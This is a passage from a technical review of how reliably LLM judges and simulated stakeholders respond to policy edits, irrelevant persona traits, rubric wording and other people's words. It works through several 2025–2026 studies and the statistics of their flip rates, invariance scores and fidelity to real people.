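For the content edit, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of behaviour. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. Switching from strict to lenient should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe". The directional ratio is the share of changed verdicts that go in this direction.

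In doubtful cases, the strict policy also tells the judge to default to "unsafe", and the lenient policy tells it to lean towards "safe". Some of the flips may be responses to these instructions rather than to the new thresholds. A tester would introduce the same problem by describing the resident as more tolerant of noise and adding "if in doubt, assume she would accept". A tester who wants to know whether the judge weighs her tolerance correctly should leave that line out.

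Most of the trajectories came from ASSEBench, a collection of agent records that Luo, Dai and colleagues labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard in *AgentAuditor* (2025). Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. They sampled 150 of each, although only about a tenth of the collection is ambiguous, and added 200 trajectories from R-Judge, another benchmark, which doesn't have separate strict and lenient labels. The split is meant to separate flips that may reflect real doubt about a case from flips that such doubt can't explain.

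### Comparing the two responses

Each judge read the base policy three times at temperature zero and each rewrite once. The repeated readings gave a measure of repeat noise. Four of the judges are small, cheap models of the kind developers use for routine monitoring. The fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was the flagship of its model family.

| Judge | Repeat noise | Excess flip rate, equivalent rewrites | Flip rate, strict to lenient | Flips to "safe" / to "unsafe" | Directional ratio |
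|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 122 / 1 | 0.992 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 64 / 0 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 141 / 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 70 / 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 118 / 0 | 1.000 |

Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini changed their verdicts more often under equivalent rewrites than when they read the same policy again, and the difference is statistically significant for all three. GPT-5.6-sol showed no such increase. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek (9.1 per cent) and Claude Haiku (6.4 per cent), while Gemini was most sensitive to changes in syntax (10.4 per cent).

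The judges in Weng and colleagues' study reacted much more strongly to a relaxed policy than to equivalent rewrites, which does not support the paper's conclusion that they react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 31 to 66 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge, after subtracting repeat noise. For the four small models, that is between four and fifty times the excess over repeat noise under equivalent rewrites. The most disruptive single rewrite, the change of syntax for Gemini, had about a third of the effect of the relaxed policy. Of the 516 verdicts that flipped when the policy was relaxed, 515 went in the expected direction.

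If a tester made equal numbers of content edits and equivalent rewrites and then picked a flipped verdict at random, the study's raw flip rates imply that the chance a content edit caused the flip would be about 80 per cent for Gemini and between 88 and 91 per cent for the others. For a judge that could not tell the two kinds of edit apart, the chance would be 50 per cent. The study-based figures are approximate because the two kinds of edit used somewhat different sets of trajectories.

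Three of the four small models still changed some verdicts because of wording alone, and a few per cent is enough to matter in a close comparison. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5 and 10.5 per cent of verdicts flipped. DeepSeek's rate was 5 per cent, the same as its repeat noise, so its excess flip rate was zero. But nine of its ten flips were towards "unsafe". If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The notes may have made the policy seem stricter, and a line such as "profile verified by the council" could have a similar effect on a stakeholder judge.

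### How firm the small effects are

The correction for repeat noise may have hidden part of the wording effect in the two GPT models. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three identical runs as a judge's reference verdict, but define repeat noise as the rate at which two single runs disagree. As in Yagubyan's study, a single run disagrees with the majority less often than with another single run. If Weng and colleagues counted flips against the majority verdict, subtracting the full repeat noise removes up to twice as much as it should. The true excess would then lie between 1.1 and 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and between −0.8 and 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol.

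A second analysis in the paper suggests that they did count flips this way. For GPT-5.4-mini, it puts the odds of a flip under a rewrite at 2.38 times the baseline odds. That ratio would be only about 1.2 with a baseline of 6.8 per cent, but it comes to 2.4 with half that baseline, which is how often a single run differed from the majority of its three runs.

The differences between judges are also unstable. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment later, Gemini's excess fell from 7.6 to 3.2 per cent, possibly because the provider had updated the model. With a differently structured base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the small judges to the most sensitive, at 6.1 per cent, and Claude Haiku had the lowest excess, at 0.5 per cent. Gemini's result is also uncertain because its answer to the rewritten policy was malformed in 153 of 735 comparisons. Counting all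 of these as flips would raise its excess from 7.6 to 26.6 per cent. A tester therefore can't rely on a published ranking to judge how sensitive a model will be to the wording of resident descriptions.

The judges responded far more consistently to the relaxed policy. Across the later run, the second policy and a third benchmark, switching from strict to lenient changed between 24 and 71 per cent of the small judges' verdicts, always from "unsafe" to "safe".

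Numerical verdicts can also depend on how a rating scale is numbered, which ought not to matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while keeping the description of each level, then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the original scores no better than two runs with the same numbering agreed with each other, and the reversal affected every judge to some degree.

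### What the Policy Invariance Score measures

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, on which 1 is perfect:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero, and R is the directional ratio. U is the share of a judge's flips that occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues call these flips "unreasonable". The factor of 5 spreads the scores out so that the worst result is close to zero.

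| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4E | 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0044 | 0 |
| 0.3(1 − R) | 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024 | 0 |
| 0.3U | 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.0540 | 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.0930 |
| Total | 0.0608 | 0.0930 |
| Score | 0.70 ("Moderate") | 0.54 ("Fragile") |
| Score without U | 0.97 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.6-sol did better than GPT-5.4-mini on both E and R but scored lower. The unreasonable share accounts for 89 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's deduction and all of GPT-5.6-sol's.

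That share isn't corrected for repeat noise, so it counts every flip on a clear case, including those that would have occurred if the judge had read the original policy again. If a judge's flips were pure noise, spread evenly over the five rewrites and all the cases, about 40 per cent would count as unreasonable, because three of the five rewrites are equivalent and about two thirds of the ASSEBench cases given to Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were clear (3/5 × 2/3). GPT-5.6-sol, which had the same set-up, scored 31 per cent. It flipped no more often under equivalent rewrites than between identical runs, so its "unreasonable" flips may all be repeat noise.

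The mix of cases also favours GPT-5.4-mini. Half of its ASSEBench cases were clear, so pure noise would have given it a share of only 30 per cent. Weng and colleagues also report the excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which is a fairer measure. This rate was 2.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini's readable answers. All four rates are significantly above zero, but much smaller than one might expect from shares of 18 to 43 per cent.

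The score also doesn't reward a judge for responding strongly to a change of content. R depends only on the direction of the flips, so a judge that changed just one verdict in 200 when the policy was relaxed would get the maximum R if that change was in the right direction. If that judge also ignored every equivalent rewrite, it could score a perfect 1 while almost never changing its verdicts. The separate figures for repeat noise, excess flips and the strict-to-lenient response are more useful than the total.

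### How many verdicts should have changed?

A directional ratio of 1 shows that the judges' verdicts changed in the right direction, but not whether they changed by the right amount. On clear cases, switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped between 30 and 68 per cent of the small judges' verdicts, even though the human labels for those cases are the same under both standards. The judges may have overreacted, but the policies that Weng and colleagues wrote are not the standards behind the labels, and Luo and colleagues relabelled only the records that annotators had flagged as borderline. Without the correct verdict for each trajectory under each policy, the size of the response is hard to interpret.

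*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) did have such a target, and its result was much less favourable. The study gave 13 judges requests that people might send to a chatbot. Each request had human labels for topic and severity, which determined the correct verdict under any policy. One altered policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another declared even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. On requests in four languages, the two policies should have changed over 15 per cent of the verdicts, but they changed about 5 per cent on average. The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they had mostly been applying what they learned in training.

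The judges followed the altered policies better when the task did not look like a safety task. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most judges also had no trouble applying a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. This makes it unlikely that they had simply misunderstood the altered definitions.

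The two studies are consistent if a written policy can easily make a model more or less cautious but can't easily make it apply a definition that conflicts with its training. Weng and colleagues' lenient policy calls for less caution overall, while Alloula and colleagues' policies redefine what counts as unsafe. A stakeholder judge might likewise easily simulate a resident who is more tolerant of noise but fail to simulate one who wants the square to be as loud as possible at night. Tests should therefore include some people with unusual preferences.

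Editing a single clause gives a more precise test. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe cases and deleted from the policy only the rule that each one had violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialized in enforcing policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent. In the night market case, the tester could delete only the resident's wish for quiet from her description and check whether the judge still rejects the market.

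### A judge that reads only the rubric

All of these edits change the policy or rubric (the list of criteria for judging something) but not the case, so a judge could respond well to them while largely or even entirely ignoring the case. For example, a stakeholder judge that ignored the proposals might reject the night market, a new library and a bench with equal confidence because the resident values quiet. Its verdicts would stay the same if her description were reworded. If the description instead said she was easy-going, the judge would accept all three, for a directional ratio of 1.

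Weng and colleagues' results rule out the pure form of this failure. They used the same strict policy and the same lenient policy for every trajectory, so a judge that read only the policy would have flipped either all its verdicts or none, apart from noise. A partial form remains possible, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which judged whether answers to medical questions met criteria written by clinicians.

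They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the questions or the answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80 and 88 per cent. Always guessing the more common verdict would give 50 per cent. Words such as "fail" and "not" appeared more often in criteria that the judge marked as not met.

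This does not show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If one criterion requires the exact starting dose of a drug and another requires only general advice, most answers will fail the first and pass the second, and a classifier could learn this pattern even from a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran two further experiments to address it.

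In one test, the researchers kept the question and criterion fixed and had another model write two answers, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. A good judge should pass the first and fail the second.

| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer, failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying answer, passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
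| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge changed its verdict as intended in only 37.7 per cent of the 493 pairs. Of the 274 pairs in which its verdicts differed, 68 per cent changed in the intended direction, compared with at least 99 per cent in the strict-to-lenient test.

Qwen's poor result seems to fit a judge that read the answers badly, or one with a lot of repeat noise, better than a judge that read only the criterion. A judge that read only the criterion would have given both answers in a pair the same verdict nearly every time, but Qwen did so in 44 per cent of pairs. It passed 59 per cent of the satisfying answers and 40 per cent of the violating ones. At those pass rates, unrelated verdicts would have matched in 48 per cent of pairs, so Qwen's verdict on one answer is almost no help in predicting its verdict on the other. Bagaria and colleagues ran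 the models at a temperature of 1 and did not subtract repeat noise. Some of the answers may also have failed to satisfy or violate the criterion as intended, despite a manual check.

In the other experiment, they kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases for the model Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent for Llama's. Nearly all the remaining answers failed both the criterion and its reverse. A judge that returns "not met" by default would produce this pattern, but a sound judge might too. If a criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and its reverse asks for advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The same can happen when a tester reverses a resident's preference that is irrelevant to the proposal.

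With more recent models, verdicts can be predictable from the rubric even when the judge reads the case carefully. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to grade security reports, some correct and some with planted flaws. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 96 per cent of the correct reports when it used a checklist written by a person. It passed 4 per cent when it used a twelve-item checklist written by a model, because that checklist required things the task did not. Someone who saw only the checklists could have predicted most of these verdicts. But with the human-written checklist, the judge also failed every flawed report, which it could not have done without reading them.

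Asgari and colleagues also presented the same checks as a list, as a paragraph and as a set of ratings. The format changed the pass rate of correct security reports by only a few points. It made a larger difference when the judge had to decide whether answers were faithful to their sources. With ten checks, the judge passed 41 per cent of faithful answers when the checks were in a list and 75 per cent when they were in a paragraph. A single "no" on the list failed the answer, whereas the paragraph allowed the judge to overlook one doubtful inference. Similarly, a description that lists the resident's wishes as separate requirements could make her seem harder to please than one that describes them together.

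A tester has to edit the proposal as well to find out whether it affects a stakeholder judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates such edits for the texts that judges score, some preserving the meaning and others changing it. For the resident who values quiet, the tester could replace the night market with a silent reading room that creates the same sixty jobs. If the judge still answers "reject", it probably based its verdict on her description alone.

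## Simulated users told which preferences matter

A judge that reads both the description and the proposal can still rely on the wrong part of the description. Suppose the resident's description also mentions that she invests her savings cautiously. That shouldn't affect whether she accepts music until midnight. An irrelevant edit adds or changes something that has no bearing on the case being judged, and a selective judge gives the same verdict before and after it.

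It isn't always obvious which preferences are irrelevant. If cautious investors tend to dislike crowds, a model that knows only that an investor is cautious with her savings might reasonably guess that she dislikes crowds too. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by stating in the description that the person has no preference on the matter, so the model doesn't have to guess.

### Three versions of one description

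In each test, Ren and colleagues change one attribute of a simulated user, the target attribute, and ask the model about something unrelated. A description that sets the target attribute is a target persona. For example, one persona prefers variable outcomes and its opposite prefers stable ones. The model then picks a phone case for the user in either strong tangerine or washed pewter. Both cases have the same price, fit and grip. The description treats colour in one of three ways.

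| Version | What it adds about colour | What should happen when the attitude to risk is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing | No fixed answer, since the model may infer a taste in colour |
| Directional | "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes." | Pewter both times |
| Neutral | "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation." | The same mix of answers both times |

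The main measure, non-target sensitivity, is the total variation distance between the model's answers for the two opposite personas. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same options,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|.

Suppose a judge must predict whether a resident would choose red or grey awnings for the market stalls, and her description says that she doesn't care about colour. The judge picks red with probability 0.70 if she values quiet and 0.45 if she values jobs. The distance between the two distributions is ½(|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25. If the judge picked red with probability 0.70 both times, the distance would be zero. Neutrality requires only that her view of quiet and jobs doesn't change the split, which can be uneven.

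Ren and colleagues count a distance above 0.15 as a failure. They could read exact probabilities from their models, but a tester who has to estimate them from repeated runs needs many of them. With 20 runs per version and a true probability of 0.5 in both, the estimated distance would exceed 0.15 by chance about 27 per cent of the time.

Two other measures catch models that seem stable for the wrong reason. Directional fidelity error is how far the model's answers are from those of someone who always picks the option matching the stated preference. If the stated preference is "muted" and the model picks pewter, the muted option, with probability 0.92, the error is 0.08. Target efficacy measures whether the model still uses the target attribute where it matters, such as when choosing between a sales region with variable results and one with steady results. If the model picks the variable region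 95 per cent of the time for the risk-seeking user and 10 per cent for the cautious one, efficacy is 0.85.

### Why neutrality is the harder test

A keyword-matching judge can pass the directional version because the description names the answer. It matches the word "muted" and picks the muted option, whatever the user's attitude to risk. The neutral version names no option, so the judge can pass only if it doesn't let that attitude affect its choice.

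Ren and colleagues ran all three versions on five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using 477 test cases. They then wrote 160 new questions on unrelated matters and 40 on the target attributes, and replaced one of the five models with the smaller and newer Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Failures, directional version | Failures, neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| 477 test cases | 0 to 3.6%, depending on the model | 37.7 to 76.3% |
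| 160 new questions | At most 1 of 320 comparisons per model | 51 to 81% |

The new questions are stronger evidence than the 477 cases, which reuse only 40 question texts. All but one of those texts had also helped to select the prompts. For four of the five models, the selected prompt also called the description "directly relevant to this question", which seems to invite the model to use the attitude to risk. That line made little difference, since between 45 and 72 per cent of the cases still failed without any added instructions.

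The shifts were also systematic. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases with a large shift under both the bare and the neutral version, the two shifts had the same direction. The models seem to associate risk-taking with vivid colours, and the association mostly persists after a statement of indifference. The association was strongest when the choice was between vivid and muted colours, where all 40 new questions failed in every model. When the choice was between equally saturated red and blue, the number of failures ranged from none to 39 of 40.

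A bold person with "no consistent leaning" still has to pick something, and might pick the bold colour on a whim. To exclude this explanation, Ren and colleagues tested two models with a rule that the user takes whichever option is listed first if the options differ only in colour. The average distance fell, but between 6 and 18 of every 20 questions still failed. An effect also remained with three other wordings of the neutral statement, including one that called the user "indifferent".

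Another remedy is to let the model answer that the user is indifferent. This removed nearly all the influence of risk on colour for Qwen2.5-32B, but little of it for Gemma-2-27B. OLMo-2-32B became stable on colour, but on the questions about risk, its response to risk fell to 13 per cent of what it was under the bare version. A tester who adds "no opinion" to a stakeholder judge's possible verdicts should therefore check that the judge still gives an opinion when the resident has one.

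When asked what the description said about the user's preference, the models usually reported correctly that the user was neutral. In 515 of 800 comparisons, however, a model reported this correctly and its choice still shifted. Asking a judge to repeat the resident's preferences is therefore a poor check on whether it will apply them.

In the directional version, saying that the user liked muted colours also made some models choose the steadier sales region. OLMo-2's target efficacy on the new questions fell to 77 per cent of its value under the bare version. Adding a firm preference on an unrelated matter can therefore stabilise answers about that matter but weaken the response to the value under test.

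Ren and colleagues also blocked the models' attention to the persona during the comparison of options, and the unwanted influence fell by 72 to 88 per cent. The same block reduced the response to risk on relevant questions to about 3 per cent of its former size. These models apparently use the same route for relevant and irrelevant traits, which may explain why instructions do so little to separate them.

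### Small leaks in large panels

Irrelevant details can distort the measured effect of a relevant preference. In 60 investment choices, the description said the user was neutral about colour, and each fund had a brochure described as vivid or muted. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and the stable fund had the muted one, risk-seeking users chose the volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often than cautious users did. Swapping the colours reduced the difference to 69.5 points. Three of the five models produced this drop, and the other two showed almost none. If the night market's leaflet is brightly coloured and the library's is grey, a comparison of the two proposals could partly reflect the leaflets.

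Ren and colleagues also derive how a leak affects a panel of simulated residents. Suppose that nobody on the panel cares about the colour of the awnings, but the model picks red for each of the n residents with probability ½ + δ. The majority then picks red with probability of roughly Φ(2δ√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.05, that is 84 per cent for 100 residents and above 99.9 per cent for 1,000. A larger panel therefore makes the council more confident in a preference that no resident's description contains.

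The full three-way comparison covers only open models from 2024 to 2026. Eight larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered only the bare version, on 16 everyday choices such as wallpapers and notification sounds. Giving the persona a taste for risk shifted every model's choices towards the bolder options, by 10 to 80 percentage points. These shifts are harder to call errors because the descriptions did not mention style and the comparison persona was explicitly cautious.

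Ren and colleagues took two of the eight models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, and tried instructions meant to limit a persona's influence on unrelated choices. The table counts successes among 18 combinations of model, task and persona in which a risk-seeking or frugal persona had clearly affected such choices. An instruction succeeded if it removed at least about 70 per cent of that influence and kept at least 60 per cent of the persona's intended effect.

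| Instruction | Successes out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Limit the trait to decisions about risk or money, and assume ordinary tastes elsewhere | 14 |
| Assume ordinary tastes elsewhere | 14 |
| Limit the trait to decisions about risk or money | 8 |
| Do not let the trait affect unrelated choices | 5 |
| Label the question as not being about risk | 4 |

The two best instructions give the model another preference to follow rather than making it neutral. A rule that names the deciding attribute works better still. When the prompt specified which of two stated preferences settled the question, the distance for the five open models fell to between 0.001 and 0.003. But the rule's writer must already know which preference is relevant to the case, and working that out is a large part of a stakeholder judge's purpose.

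### Finding the relevant preference in a long profile

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can find the relevant preferences themselves. They turned 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes, into profiles of about 200 statements each. The profiles differ on two axes, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. Each profile also includes one of 16 combinations of four style preferences: long or short answers, hard or easy reading, a confident or hesitant tone, and a warm or cold tone.

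GPT-4o then wrote replies to 24 questions that people had put to chatbots, such as whether family is important. For each question, one reply suited one side of a survey item and the other suited it less, and GPT-4o rewrote both in the different styles. Combining every profile with every question, four style variations and six kinds of comparison gave 18 × 16 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs to judge. The judge had to pick the reply that the person in the profile would prefer. The replies differed in values in four of the six kinds of comparison, and only in style in the other two.

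Four of the six judges were general language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two were reward models, which developers train to score answers by how much people would like them. The best judge chose correctly 42 per cent of the time without a profile and just under 75 per cent with the full profile. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when the prompt included only the relevant preferences.

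That gap of about 25 points probably overstates how much the irrelevant statements lower accuracy. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when it saw the relevant preferences alone, so the selection guaranteed near-perfect accuracy in that condition. GPT-4.1 was also stronger than the judges that read the full profiles. A cleaner comparison would give the same judge the same pairs with 1, 10, 50 and 200 statements. Still, the selection shows that the replies contained enough information for a capable model to choose correctly.

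Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by five to six points for GPT-4.1 mini and two to four for Qwen-2.5-7B when the profile contained values. One profile described a person who did not consider God important in their life but favoured traditional norms for children. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini chose a reply that affirmed faith. When it reasoned step by step, it picked out the statement about God and chose the reply that acknowledged secular alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, though its built-in reasoning was switched off and its answers had a length limit. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

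Ghate and colleagues also had the judges choose between a reply that expressed the person's values in a style they disliked and one that had the right style but fitted their values less well. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the judges favoured style over values by about 33 percentage points on average, and by 46.6 points in the most extreme case. The bias remained when the profile contained four statements of each kind instead of 200 about values and four about style, so that imbalance doesn't explain it.

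Without a stated priority, neither choice is strictly wrong. Someone might well prefer a friendly reply they half agree with to a cold one they fully agree with. But style should rarely decide a verdict on a policy. A resident who likes plain, warm language would still oppose the night market if the council described it in that language. A tester could rewrite the proposal in the resident's preferred style, leave the closing time and the music unchanged, and check that the judge still rejects it.

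### A trait stated alone and in a full profile

A tester who studies one preference at a time may also overestimate how much it will matter in a longer description. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance, affected forced choices between two answers. They used seven pairs of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version with further training.

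The effect of an attribute is the change in the log-odds of one answer over the other when only that attribute changes. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a single attribute into a full profile, its effect in the base models shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent of its size in isolation. Suppose a stated wish for quiet, on its own, raises the log-odds of "reject" by 2. An undecided judge would then reject the market 88 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of that effect remained in a full profile, the probability of rejection would rise from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

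Some shrinkage is reasonable because a trait stated alone is the model's only information about the person, whereas a full profile supplies much more. If nothing else is known, "retired" may suggest that someone likes quiet, but it should add little once the profile describes her evenings. A direct statement about the matter in question should keep much more of its effect. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the effect shrank because of the meaning of the other details, the length of the prompt or the position of the trait. The remaining effects are also small enough for numerical rounding to matter. The 3 per cent figure for Qwen2.5 comes from a run at higher precision than the other models used.

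The pattern of effects may change along with their size. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much further training had amplified or reduced each attribute's effect when it was stated alone, then used these multipliers to predict the trained model's answers to full profiles. For inserted traits in Qwen2.5, multipliers fitted on the full profiles predicted better than those borrowed from the attributes stated alone. When the prompts were reworded, refitted multipliers also predicted better than borrowed ones in all six pairs tested. A tester therefore can't measure a judge's response to "values quiet" in a one-line description and scale the result to a page-long profile.

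A smaller experiment with 24 questions tested relevance more directly. Each description gave the person's country, the United States or India, and a preference that was either relevant to the question or not. A selective judge should give the country less weight when the preference is relevant. Further training shifted the country's relative influence in that direction in three models and in the opposite direction in Qwen3.5. The result was unclear in two other models.

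### Other people's words in the prompt

When a stakeholder's description comes from a conversation, such as a thread on the council's consultation page, it includes what other people wrote. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined how much other people's words affect the prediction. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, involving 851 users whose stance a model had to predict. With each user's last message hidden, GPT-5.2 predicted "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Its prediction matched the stance a model assigned after reading the full conversation in 77.6 per cent of cases.

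Zhang and colleagues then had a model revise the last message written by someone else and ran the prediction again. They scored each stance as −1, 0 or 1, and the original average was 0.179.

| Revision of the other person's message | Change in average stance | Change relative to 0.179 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Explanation that addresses the user's concerns | +0.031 | +17.5% |
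| New arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The percentages make the shifts look larger than they are. A change of 0.080 would result if eight in every hundred predictions moved up one step and the rest stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues found the same overall pattern in 1,200 further conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX share offering. In those conversations, paraphrasing changed the average by −0.003 and new arguments changed it by +0.061.

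The paper presents the audit as a test of sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter, but only the paraphrase is such a change. The new arguments were generated with a prompt for text "designed to persuade" the user towards a more positive or neutral view. The model making the prediction was instructed to estimate the user's stance after the conversation and to consider how the arguments might have influenced it. It had therefore been asked to estimate a shift towards the arguments. It is unknown whether the real users would have moved that far, and the models' predictions differed. For Claude, new arguments raised the average by 0.079 when Sonnet 4.6 made the predictions and by 0.302 when Qwen3.5-Plus did.

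The tiny average effect of paraphrasing suggests little systematic bias, but individual stances could still have flipped, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In a side analysis, Zhang and colleagues regenerated the paraphrases with different instructions or temperatures, and 7 to 8 per cent of the predicted stances changed, which suggests that some flips did occur. Part of this may be random variation, since they did not report how often stances changed when the same prompt was repeated.

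For the night market, the tester has to decide whether the judge is predicting the resident's verdict before or after she reads the replies to her comment. If a stallholder replies that the musicians will play without amplifiers, that is new information about the proposal, and her verdict may rightly change. If the stallholder says only that everyone loves a market, her stated values give no reason for a change. Either change is an error if the judge is predicting her verdict before she reads the replies, but predicting it afterwards requires a theory of how persuadable she is.

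### What invented profiles leave out

The evidence indicates that the tested models usually follow a preference that the description names. They are much less reliable at ignoring a trait when the description names no preference for the choice, and at finding one relevant statement among many. The first weakness is better established, because Ren and colleagues varied the neutral statement and still found the weakness on new questions.

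All these tests require someone to declare what is relevant. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their standard comes from the prompt and not from human behaviour. That standard is enough to show that a judge departs from its description, but real descriptions seldom come with such a declaration. Suppose a tester adds to the resident's description that she starts work at five in the morning, intending it as an irrelevant detail about her job. It could be the reason she wants quiet, and a judge that took it into account would fail the test for making a sensible inference.

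Basing profiles on real answers solves only part of the problem. Ghate and colleagues based their profiles on 18 people's survey answers, but they chose the correct reply in each pair with a rule that matches replies to those answers. None of the 18 said which reply they preferred. The less suitable reply was sometimes just more neutral, and a religious person might prefer a balanced answer to one that agrees with them. In a separate test against US survey data, Zhou and colleagues' models got the direction of differences between social groups right 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on it 95 per cent of the time.

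## Simulated raters compared with real people

A judge can respond steadily and in the right direction to a description and still misjudge the person. For example, it may predict that the woman who prefers quiet to jobs will oppose the night market, when she welcomes it because her brother has a stall there. Fidelity is agreement between the judge's verdict and the person's own, so measuring it requires asking the person. When the two verdicts differ, the description may have left out something decisive, such as the brother's stall, in which case even a perfect reader would fail. Or the description may have been sufficient and the judge drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by treating a preference for quiet as a veto. Most comparisons with real people measure only the combined error from these two sources. Perfect agreement is also unrealistic, since people don't always repeat their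 own answers.

### Predicting a rating the model has not seen

Fish and colleagues introduced their version of this comparison in 2023 and later updated it to use GPT-4o. Each of their 100 participants answered open questions about abortion, then rated how well five statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. The model read one participant's answers and their ratings of four statements, then predicted their rating of the fifth. Repeating this for every statement and participant gave 500 predictions, which were off by 0.93 points on average.

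Fish and colleagues also checked whether the model put ratings in the right order, because their procedure for choosing representative statements uses only that order. Among pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed, the model ordered 86.7 per cent correctly. A judge that gave every statement the same rating would score 50 per cent, because a tie counts as half correct.

A judge could beat 50 per cent without using any information about what individual participants think, if it used only which statements are popular or which participants give high ratings. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on pairs of ratings of the same statement, which rules out popularity as an explanation, and on pairs from the same participant, which rules out that person's generosity.

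| Judge | All pairs | Same statement | Same participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only which statements are popular | Can exceed 50% | 50% | Can exceed 50% |
| Knows only who rates generously | Can exceed 50% | Can exceed 50% | 50% |
| Knows both, but not who agrees with what | Can exceed 50% | Can exceed 50% | Can exceed 50% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 83.3% | 87.4% |

The controls rule out the judges in the first two rows, but they don't strictly rule out the one in the third row, which adds a statement's popularity to a person's generosity. Fish and colleagues still conclude that their model captures how person and statement interact. They are probably right, since the five statements took distinct positions on a divisive subject and a judge could not predict much from general popularity. A stricter control would use two participants who rank the same two statements in opposite orders. A judge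 that only adds popularity and generosity must predict the same order for both, so it would be right exactly half the time.

The 86.7 per cent figure also doesn't show how much the model learned from the participants' opinions and how much from their four other ratings. A council that has only a resident's letter about noise would give its judge a harder task.

### Allowing for the judge's errors

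The original guarantee of fair representation assumed that the judge predicts every rating perfectly. In a 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Fish and colleagues assumed only that each prediction is within β points of the truth. This weakens the guarantee by 2β, because the judge can overrate the statement someone receives by up to β and underrate the one they would have preferred by the same amount. If β is 1, the guarantee rules out cases where every member of a large enough group would rate the same alternative statement more than two points above the one they received, but it allows smaller gaps. Errors in generating the statements weaken the guarantee further. The paper also proves that no procedure can avoid the 2β loss in the worst case.

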